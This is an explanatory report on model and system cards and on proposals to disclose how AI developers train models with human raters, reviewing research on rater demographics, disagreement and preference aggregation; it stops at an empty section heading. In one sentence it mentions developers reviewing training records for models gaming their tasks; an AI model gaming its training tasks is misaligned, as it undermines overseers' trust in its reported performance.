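# Model Cards and the Disclosure of AI Training Processes and Rater Demographics

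## What is a model card, and where do human raters enter training?

A model card is a short, structured document about a trained machine-learning model. It describes the model's intended uses, how well it performs and for which groups of people, what data its makers used, and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now publish a longer document, usually called a "system card", with each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. A single paragraph near the front covers the workers who compare and test the models' answers for the company.

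Raters are people whom a developer pays or invites to judge, compare or write model outputs for training or testing. Other authors call them annotators, labellers or crowd workers. One proposal would require developers to publish a detailed account of how they train their models, including rater demographics, which are group-level facts such as the raters' countries, languages, ages, education or religion. Assessing that proposal requires knowing where human judgment enters training and what existing documents, such as model cards, were meant to do.

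### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model until it predicts well which words follow a given passage. This stage doesn't require anyone to rate answers. Human judgment enters through the people who wrote the text, most of whom never had a chatbot in mind, and the staff who choose the sources and set the filters. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models as its sources, and says it removes duplicates and filters the rest. These choices affect the model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for its GPT-6 Astra model lists the composition of the pretraining data among the improvements to the model's alignment, meaning how closely it behaves as its makers intend.

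A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that it tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased speech. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, in which people write prompts with good answers and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. A writer drafting a reply to someone quarrelling with a sibling over an inheritance, for example, has to decide how blunt to be and how much weight to give family harmony. The developer's instructions settle some of these decisions, and the rest depend on the writer's own habits. When a model drafts the examples, these decisions shift to the people who wrote its instructions and chose which drafts to keep.

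Raters are most involved in the stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne describes its simplest version in four steps. First, raters rank several possible answers to the same prompt by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Second, if more than one rater judged an answer, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses these judgments, called preference data, to build a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' judgments and can score any answer. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers more often. A popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the last two steps and trains the language model directly on the preference data.

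The second step can greatly affect the advice a model gives. Suppose a user asks how to tell her parents that she is leaving their religion. One answer urges her to be candid, the other to wait, and three of five raters prefer the candid answer. Under majority vote, the developer records only that the candid answer won, and the data does not show that two raters disagreed. The developer could instead record a 60 per cent preference. If many similar comparisons come out the same way, the reward model scores candour higher, and the finished model tends to recommend it to everyone who asks, including people in countries where most raters would have preferred the advice to wait.

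In AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater. It compares two answers, usually against a list of written principles, and its choices become the preference data. This is faster and cheaper than hiring people. The judgment now comes from whoever wrote the principles and, less visibly, from everyone whose writing and ratings shaped the judging model, so human raters may still have an indirect influence. Anthropic says its training after pretraining aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the company's "constitution", a published statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Its training summary does not break down how much of the judging people did and how much models did.

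Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a set of tests. A computer checks the result and gives the reward. People still pick the tasks and write the tests, and a careless test can reward the wrong thing, but a rater's nationality has little bearing on whether code runs. Developers mix and repeat these later stages, and the proportions affect how much of training a report on rater demographics would cover. It would cover only part, but that part has the most influence on tone, advice, refusals and contested questions, where cultures differ most.

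### Raters and data vendors

A rater typically sees a prompt and two or more answers, and picks the best one using a set of guidelines. Some raters also write answers, explain their choices, or try to provoke the model into bad behaviour so that the developer can correct it. Anthropic names three kinds of work: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Developers often hire these raters through data vendors. The developer writes the task and guidelines and signs a contract, and the vendor recruits, screens, manages and pays the workers and sends back their judgments. Anthropic engages its crowd workers through what it calls data work platforms. It commits to using platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working conditions "regardless of location", and it puts its wellness standards into the procurement contracts. Anthropic's paragraph doesn't give the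 number of workers, their countries or languages, or their rates of pay. An arrangement like this probably leaves much of the information about raters with the vendor, so a developer that had to publish demographics might first have to write the request into its contracts.

The developer still makes the decisions that determine what the ratings mean. Coyne lists them: how many raters to use and with what qualifications, whether to make the pool representative of the population, how to word the instructions, how to check the work, how to combine conflicting answers, and whether to drop a rater who gives too many unexpected responses. Dropping raters can change the make-up of the pool after recruitment. For example, a developer may check raters against "gold" answers that its own staff wrote. If raters from one background disagree with those answers more often, the check will remove more of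 them.

How much this matters depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which developers seldom make explicit. Under "extension", raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would, so the designers may overrule them freely. Under "evidence", raters supply information the designers lack, such as expert knowledge or knowledge of what a community finds offensive. For the latter, the pool should work like an opinion poll. Under "authority", raters settle the question as representatives of the public, a sort of "mini-legislature", so they must be selected randomly or representatively, and the designers must agree to be bound by their decisions.

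These distinctions affect what a developer should report. If raters only apply the company's views, readers learn more from the guidelines than from the raters' demographics. The demographics are the main evidence, however, when a company claims that its raters speak for the public. A reader given a table of ages and nationalities without the instructions could not tell which case applied.

### From model cards to system cards

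In the 2010s researchers found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, after companies had already put the systems to use. Developers mostly compared models by a single score over a whole test set, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the original model card to report scores for separate groups, and for combinations of groups such as older women, in one or two pages.

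"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper includes two completed examples, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The intended use section of that card lists light applications, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and rules out detecting emotion. The quantitative analysis breaks errors down by age and gender and shows that the model too often labelled older men as smiling when they were not. The caveats note that the test data had no labels for race or skin type.

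The other example was Perspective API's toxicity detector, which scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The model learned from crowd workers' opinions about which comments were rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The card defines "toxic" and names some of the forums that supplied comments, but it does not describe the crowd workers.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted the details of who annotated the data, with what instructions and for what pay, to appear in separate documentation accompanying the dataset. They pointed to proposals such as *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which borrowed its idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet's questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution,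 and maintenance. They are meant both to inform people who might use the dataset and to make its creators think while they are still collecting the data. One question covers who took part in the collection (students, crowd workers, contractors) and how they were paid. The general list has no question about the labellers' backgrounds, though Gebru and colleagues cite data statements, a proposal for language data that would record facts such as the labellers' native language.

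They tested drafts with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams were likely to skip the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads those questions across the other sections.

This division of labour left a gap for today's language models. Rater details go in the dataset's documentation instead of the model card, and that documentation is released with the dataset. When a company keeps its preference data private, it doesn't have to release the documentation, and outsiders get neither.

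System cards grew from a different concern, that cards for individual models don't show how a whole product behaves. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, cites Meta's 2022 argument for system cards. Meta argued that a product often combines several models, and that the same image classifier may help to flag harmful posts in one place and recommend posts in another. OpenAI told the agency that documentation should also cover protections such as access controls and monitoring for abuse. Meanwhile, developers disclosed less detail about training. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited the Mitchell paper but declined to describe the model's size, dataset construction or training method.

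The old template may have fitted general-purpose chatbots badly partly because they have no short list of intended uses for which to report error rates. Another reason may be that developers made commitments about catastrophic risk. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has promised to test its models regularly against danger thresholds, such as help with biological weapons, and to publish the findings, which it does partly in system cards. The page counts of the Fable 5.1 card reflect this, with about 30 pages on those tests, nearly 50 on whether the model behaves as intended, and some 40 on capabilities. The summary of training data and process fits on one page, although a later part spends about seven pages reviewing training records for problems such as models gaming their tasks.

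OpenAI's cards have similar proportions. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is more than 70 pages long, the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has one section on data and training among many on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, threats and safeguards. Developers don't change the training summary much between releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones.

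### Documents, standards, duties and audits

A model card is a voluntary document. Mitchell and colleagues made it flexible, told companies they need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and accepted that its accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, so the quality of model cards varies. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, cites an analysis of many cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. A company can also disclose less about a new release than about the last one. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67 per cent from one web collection. NTIA found that for LLaMA 2 the company mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data.

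A reporting standard, usually compared to the nutrition label on food, specifies what developers must disclose, in what form and to whom. A standard makes gaps visible. NTIA argued that when each company designs its own card, readers struggle to compare models or to tell whether a company left something out to hide it or because the answer is unknown. A standard can be voluntary if an industry body adopts it and members sign up.

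The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) under the Act. Unlike a system card, the summary is a form with numbered fields for the provider, the model's name, whether it derives from an earlier model, and the types and quantities of training data. Three years earlier, OpenAI had declined to describe how it constructed GPT-4's dataset.

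None of these documents establishes that its contents are true. That takes an audit, in which someone independent of the developer checks the document's statements against records or tests. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues recommended third-party audits alongside model cards. Testing a finished model is different from auditing its training. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself and brought in outside evaluators for others, and their work concerns how the model behaves. Someone checking a statement about raters would need contracts, vendor records and the preference data.

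### The proposal and its aims

The proposal would legally require developers of large models to describe each stage of training in a standard format, including who rated the outputs, what instructions the raters received, and how the company turned their judgments into a training signal. The proposal could also include an audit.

Supporters give two aims. The first is accountability for training choices. A company decides which raters to ask, what to tell them and what to do when they disagree. These decisions affect users, who don't see them being made. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights organisation, complained that because no process requires regular or comprehensive reporting, outsiders know little about the decisions developers make through RLHF or the harm those decisions might do.

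The other aim is fairer representation of cultures. The argument is that if developers had to publish the make-up of their rater pools, a narrow pool would embarrass them or put off customers, so they would recruit more widely and their models would reflect the values of more of their users. Accountability could be worthwhile even if every pool produced the same model, but fairer representation requires that raters from different backgrounds judge the same answers differently, and that enough of this difference survives training to affect the model's behavior.

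## Does it matter who the raters are?

Many studies have compared how different groups of people rate the same text, but far fewer have trained models on each group's ratings and compared the models. So there is good evidence that raters disagree, but little evidence about how much recruiting different raters would change a chatbot.

### How a pool of raters becomes a score

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links people's choices between two options to a score for each option. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

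P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The probability that raters choose one answer over the other depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, raters would choose each answer half the time, and if x scores one point higher, they would choose x about 73 per cent of the time. During training, the developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. Direct Preference Optimization fits the same formula.

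The formula has no term for who made each choice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that when people with different preferences contribute to the same data, the reward model fits the average of their choices. The paper focuses on the hypothesis that stressful working conditions may shift raters' judgments, which it does not test experimentally, but the averaging works the same way when the differences are between groups of raters.

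Suppose that group A prefers answer X to answer Y 70 per cent of the time, and group B prefers X only 20 per cent of the time. If group A supplies 80 per cent of the judgments, the pool prefers X (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 60 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores X 0.41 higher than Y. If each group supplies half the judgments, the pool prefers X only 45 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores X 0.20 lower than Y. The developer will then train the model towards answers like Y, although neither group's preferences have changed.

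| Group A's share of judgments | How often the pool prefers X | Score gap, r(X) − r(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 80% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

The left-hand column shows the label share, the fraction of all judgments that a group supplied. It can differ a lot from the group's fraction of the raters. If half the raters belong to group A and each completes four times as many comparisons as a rater from group B, group A has a label share of 80 per cent and X wins.

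How much the groups disagree matters as much as the mix of raters, because the change in the pool's preference equals the change in label share multiplied by the difference between the groups. In the example, a 30-point change in share and a 50-point difference move the pool by 15 points. If the groups differed by only 5 points, the same change in share would move the pool by 1.5 points, which could flip only comparisons that were almost tied. If both groups prefer the same answer, no mix of the two can reverse the ranking.

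How the developer combines judgments also matters, because majority voting exaggerates the larger group's lead. If the developer collects five judgments on each comparison from the pool that prefers X 60 per cent of the time, and keeps only the majority verdict, X will win about 68 per cent of the time.

### How much do groups of raters disagree?

The most detailed comparisons concern safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of age group and ethnicity, and later removed 19 for poor work. Every rater judged every conversation on 16 safety questions. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups. The team also had 173 people in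 the US and India rate a second set of 990 conversations.

In one of the conversations, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user gets back. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36 per cent of the 25 White raters and 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe. At those rates, 43 per cent of a pool that was 80 per cent White and 20 per cent Black would call the conversation unsafe, compared with 53 per cent of an evenly divided pool, so the majority verdict would change, much as in the invented example. But the groups are small, and Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration.

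Differences were less striking across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself once the analysis held other characteristics constant, but some combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to withhold a "safe" rating. A pool balanced on race and on gender separately could still have too few people from one of these combinations. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, although their text and one of their figure captions give opposite directions for it.

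Raters' beliefs may matter more than their demographics. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the US to rate 15 social media posts and answer questionnaires about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist. That score was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation for political conservatism was −0.44. Race and gender had smaller effects. Women rated the posts as more racist than men did by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of ratings. Black participants found the posts more offensive than white participants did by a similar amount, but not significantly more racist.

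Sap and colleagues then ran a second study that was closer to an ordinary annotation job, with 173 people and 571 posts. Raters with more racist beliefs still rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but politics, gender and race no longer had significant effects on those ratings. Two pools of raters with the same ages, genders and ethnicities could therefore give quite different ratings if their members held different beliefs, and a vendor that recruited by demographic quota wouldn't notice.

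Most of these raters judged whether something was unsafe or offensive. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked about other qualities too. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. When several people rated the same answer, they gave different ratings about 85 per cent of the time. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Ali and colleagues list significant differences by age, gender, political leaning and ethnicity, but none between the two countries.

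Members of the same group also often disagreed with each other. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44. Even when groups differ on average, their members can be far from unanimous, so one woman or one conservative in a pool can't represent the rest.

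### Do the trained models differ?

Ali and colleagues also tested whether these differences carry over to models trained on the ratings. They took seven language models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained separate copies on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants. Each group in a pair contributed the same number of ratings. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the outputs for toxicity and emotional awareness.

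The groups' ratings produced different models, but the differences were small. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'. Ali and colleagues describe these differences as roughly three to five percentage points. All were statistically significant, and they were specific to what the raters had judged. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

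Each comparison is between two models, each trained on labels from only one group. Real changes in recruitment would alter the mix of raters less than this. If the effect on the model is proportional to each group's share of the labels, cutting men's share from 80 per cent to 50 per cent would reduce toxicity by only about 0.01.

How the researchers handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. In a separate experiment on the whole pool's toxicity ratings, they tried five ways of handling conflicting ratings. Compared with the untrained models, keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings cut it by 0.229, majority voting cut it by 0.158, and using only the answers on which all raters agreed cut it by 0.039. Keeping every rating presumably left about three times as much training data as majority voting, which may explain part of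 its advantage. But averaging did nearly as well, even though it leaves one rating per answer, as majority voting does. The rating scale also mattered. A five-point scale cut toxicity by 0.242, and a two-way choice cut it by 0.198.

A developer could therefore recruit a varied pool and lose much of the benefit in a later processing step. It is uncertain how far the result applies to frontier models, because Ali and colleagues used small models, a few thousand ratings for each quality, and prompts on a single theme. They also measured success narrowly, using scores from GPT-4o-mini. Those scores agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but they can't show whether women, for example, would prefer the model trained on women's ratings.

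Other experiments suggest that training picks up widely shared tastes more readily than differences between groups. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models before and after training on people's preferences. After training, first answers were on average 71 characters longer, and answers over a whole conversation were 297 characters longer. People preferred the trained models, but much of that preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for length. Among answers of similar length, people most valued specific ones. If raters of every background tend to reward long, specific answers, a model trained on ratings from a more varied pool would learn much the same style.

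Training a model towards one country's culture doesn't reliably make it represent that country better. *Population Fidelity* (2026) fine-tuned models towards German or Mexican culture and scored how well they represented surveyed populations. Across 1,440 comparisons of population subgroups, the German fine-tuning improved the score in 42.5 per cent and worsened it in 49.7 per cent. The Mexican fine-tuning did about as badly. Even in Germany, the German fine-tuning improved the score in only 18 of 48 comparisons. This is indirect evidence about rater pools, because cultural fine-tuning need not use raters' preferences.

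Some evidence also comes from Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector trained on crowd workers' opinions. Sap and colleagues compared its scores with their own participants' ratings. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of participants who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot. The pattern could come from the original crowd workers, but also from the choice of comments or the training method.

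Even when a pool of raters affects a model, the model may not reflect the range of opinion in that pool. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models more than 2,200 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team should admit it. They asked the models to choose one course of action and had ten people judge each dilemma. When the people were evenly divided, a typical model still gave the same recommendation more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83 per cent of the time. Changing the pool might therefore change which answer a model gives without making it offer both.

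### Can demographics predict a person's ratings?

If group differences were large and regular, a model should predict someone's ratings better when given the person's age, gender and education. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using 5,002 American raters' judgments of whether online comments were toxic. They started with a model that learned each rater's habits from that person's past ratings, then added components shared by members of the same demographic group. As a control, they also assigned raters to groups at random.

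The real groups were no more useful than the random ones. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without group information, 62.3 with the real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. No difference for any group was statistically significant. Orlikowski and colleagues relate this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They add that group membership may still be a useful starting guess about someone whose past ratings are unknown.

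Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later tested that possibility in *Beyond Demographics*. They assembled 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five tasks: judging the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of a text. They then trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to predict individual ratings. For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, including their age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, and including an identification number for each rater improved them far more. For raters who weren't in the training data, demographics brought almost no improvement over using the text alone.

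The small benefit for familiar raters was misleading because the model was using the demographics to identify individual raters. The benefit was largest for people with a unique combination of characteristics, such as the only Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, and there was no consistent benefit for people with common combinations. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting result from Fleisig and colleagues (2023), in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

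These results and the group differences in the previous studies can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose 33 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women would call an answer unsafe. The best guess for any one person is that they would not, so knowing the person's gender doesn't improve the guess. But replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one would raise the share of "unsafe" ratings by five percentage points. A reward model learns from totals, so it can pick up a difference that doesn't help predict how an individual will rate.

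Still, individuals are hard to predict, which limits how much to expect from changing a pool. It suggests that on most items the gap between groups is closer to 5 points than to the 50 in the worked example. In Homan and colleagues' data, a statistical model that included only the rater and the conversation accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in safety ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60 per cent. Demographics aren't irrelevant, since the differences between individuals already include whatever their backgrounds contribute, but they leave much of the variation between people unexplained.

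Telling an AI judge to answer as a member of a missing group may not make up for a narrow pool of raters. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model given a demographic profile but no further training predicted individual ratings poorly. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that chat models given such a profile concentrate on a single answer, which hides the variety of opinion within the group.

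*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that the results also depend on the group. It compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, giving the judge a group's profile moved its ratings closer to that group's, whichever group it was. After tuning, the profile improved the match for majority groups but worsened it for minority groups, mainly in ratings of offensiveness. The tuned models exaggerated group differences in line with stereotypes, so AI feedback of this kind would misrepresent the minority groups it was supposed to include.

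### Are the ratings real preferences?

All of this assumes that ratings record what raters think, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many do not. They draw on decades of research in which people answered survey questions without holding an opinion, made up their minds on the spot, or changed their answers when the wording changed. For RLHF, they looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once.

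One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems as maximally harmful, but gave a score of zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the same person rated two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 36 per cent in another.

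Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14 the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, these proportions don't show how much of a whole dataset is meaningless.

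Inconsistent ratings matter more when they lean in one direction than when they are random. Random answers pull every group towards an even split, so if a fifth of all judgments were coin flips, a 50-point difference between two groups would shrink to 40 points but keep its direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found a consistent lean in a dataset of harmful requests, where the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue mathematically that errors fade as data accumulates if they are independent and centred on the true preference, but remain if they persistently lean in one direction.

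Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may be mechanical, because a rater who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

They found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in how consistent raters were, so a developer can't fix inconsistency by recruiting different kinds of people, and even a perfectly representative pool could produce unreliable ratings. Screening raters did, however, change the make-up of one pool. When Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, they lost 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White raters and none of 22 Latino raters, though with numbers this small the pattern may be chance.

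Raters also sometimes disagree because they interpret a term differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, because both can apply their own definition consistently. If people from different groups tend to read the word differently, clearer instructions might remove a gap in ratings that looks like a conflict of values.

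### Which tasks depend on the raters?

People broadly agree on what makes an answer competent. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries before having them talk to 21 language models. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, and their scores varied little. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, and those scores varied widely. Raters' backgrounds therefore probably have little effect when they compare a correct answer with a wrong one, or a clear answer with a muddled one. But Ali and colleagues found that people in their fifties rated answers about 41 per cent less helpful than younger people did, so people who agree that helpfulness matters may still disagree about which answers are helpful.

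Identity seems to matter most when the text concerns the rater's own group. The conversation about lynching is one example. Orlikowski and colleagues cite another, a finding by Goyal and colleagues (2022) about LGBTQ raters and homophobic content. But a rater's group doesn't always make a difference. Sap and colleagues expected white raters to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. In their larger set of posts, conservative raters rated such language as more offensive and more racist. For this task, a developer would have learned more from the raters' politics than from their race.

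The choice between experts and the public may affect safety ratings overall more than the demographics of the public do. Aroyo and colleagues compared their raters' majority verdicts with those of Google's own safety specialists on the same 350 conversations. The two differed on 34 per cent, and in nearly all of these the specialists called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. A company that wants raters to apply its policy would treat these differences as errors by the raters, but one that wants to know what the public finds acceptable might question its experts.

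Everyday social advice shows the weakest demographic differences so far. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 550 raters to choose between two courses of action in dilemmas about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions. Raters from England and the US both chose the empathetic option 42 per cent of the time. Men and women differed by no more than two percentage points on any of the four traits. The largest gap between age groups was six points, with the youngest raters choosing empathy 47 per cent of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41 per cent.

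These averages could hide disagreement about particular dilemmas. If one group favours assertiveness at work and deference at home, and another favours the reverse, their averages over all the dilemmas will match. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it could still pick up the difference. The result rules out large general differences between these groups, such as women being far more empathetic than men, but not differences over a specific question like whether to confront a parent.

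When developers let raters write prompts, the raters' choice of topics also influences training. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose their own topics and found that some topics were more common among people of certain backgrounds, although every topic attracted a mixture of people. A narrow pool could therefore leave some subjects out of the training data, and reweighting the ratings afterwards would not restore them.

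The evidence is thinnest on differences between cultures. Sap and colleagues used only American raters, as did both of the studies by Orlikowski and colleagues. About 93 per cent of the judgments in Taubenfeld and colleagues' data came from people in England or the US. Kirk and colleagues reached many more countries, but all their participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Ali and colleagues recruited in the US and Germany, but when they trained models on separate groups, they compared genders, political leanings and ethnicities, not the two countries.

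## What would a full account of the training process contain?

In Ali and colleagues' experiments, how the researchers handled disagreement between raters changed the models more than the choice of raters did. A report that gave only the raters' backgrounds would leave out such decisions. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) propose that developers disclose eleven things. Five concern human feedback: the pretraining data, how the developer selected and trained the raters, how it chose the examples they judged, what type of feedback they gave, and how it checked the quality of their work. Two concern the reward model: the formula used to fit it, including the treatment of disagreement, and the results of testing it. The other four are tests of the finished model, audits, the failures the developer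 expects, and its plans for detecting and correcting failures after release.

Casper and colleagues chose details that could reveal risks, such as malicious raters or a badly fitted reward model. Their list is not a legal standard, and it mostly leaves open how precise each answer should be. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of which concern the data, computing power and methods behind a model. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point, and a sample answer.

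### Pretraining and example answers

A report would begin with a list of training stages. Wan and colleagues define a stage as any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. Their sample answer lists five: pretraining, supervised instruction tuning, RLHF, fine-tuning for particular subjects, and final safety training. Developers must also give the objective of each stage, which they can do by describing its purpose, naming the mathematical quantity it minimises, or comparing test results from before and after. The sample answer for RLHF is that it "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments", which is true of most chatbots and leaves out whose preferences were used. The list would be more useful if it included quantities, such as the number of examples or judgments in each stage, so that readers could tell how much of the training relied on human raters.

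Casper and colleagues want a description of the pretraining data because a model can pick up biases before any rater sees its answers. To earn the Index's point on languages, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1 per cent of the data, give its share to two significant figures, and explain how it identified the languages. IBM reported that its data was 80 per cent English, 2.3 per cent French and 0.19 per cent Arabic. Another 6.9 per cent was in languages it couldn't identify, more than any language except English. IBM said it counted documents before the final sampling of the data, so if it then sampled some languages more heavily than others, the model learned from a different mixture. A report should therefore give the proportions that the model trained on.

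The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, for which people may write example answers. Wan and colleagues have three indicators for new human-generated data, covering where it came from, what instructions the developer gave, and how the workers were treated. To meet the last, a developer must disclose the workers' pay, locations and any labour protections. In the sample answer, a company pays its own annotators in the US $20 an hour, and its vendor pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month.

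These definitions leave several gaps:

- Developers only have to cover their five largest sources by volume. A small team that writes all the example answers about suicide or elections could go unmentioned.
- When a vendor manages the workers, the developer discloses its instructions to the vendor. The vendor may give the workers something quite different.
- Developers only have to name countries that supply at least 25 per cent of the workers. If a workforce were split evenly between five countries, the developer wouldn't have to name any of them.
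- A developer also earns the point on labour practices by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. This is honest, and useful to readers, but a law with the same rule would give companies a reason not to ask.

The three indicators also cover only data that a company acquires specifically to build the model. IBM answered that it had acquired no new human-generated data, so the questions about instructions and labour didn't apply, and it received all three points. Yet IBM lists RLHF as one of its four training stages and says the aim is to align the model with human preferences. Those preferences could have come from an existing public dataset or from another model's judgments, and IBM's answers don't show which. People rated the answers in public datasets too, so a full account would name any such dataset and include what its creators reported about the raters.

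### Collecting raters' judgments

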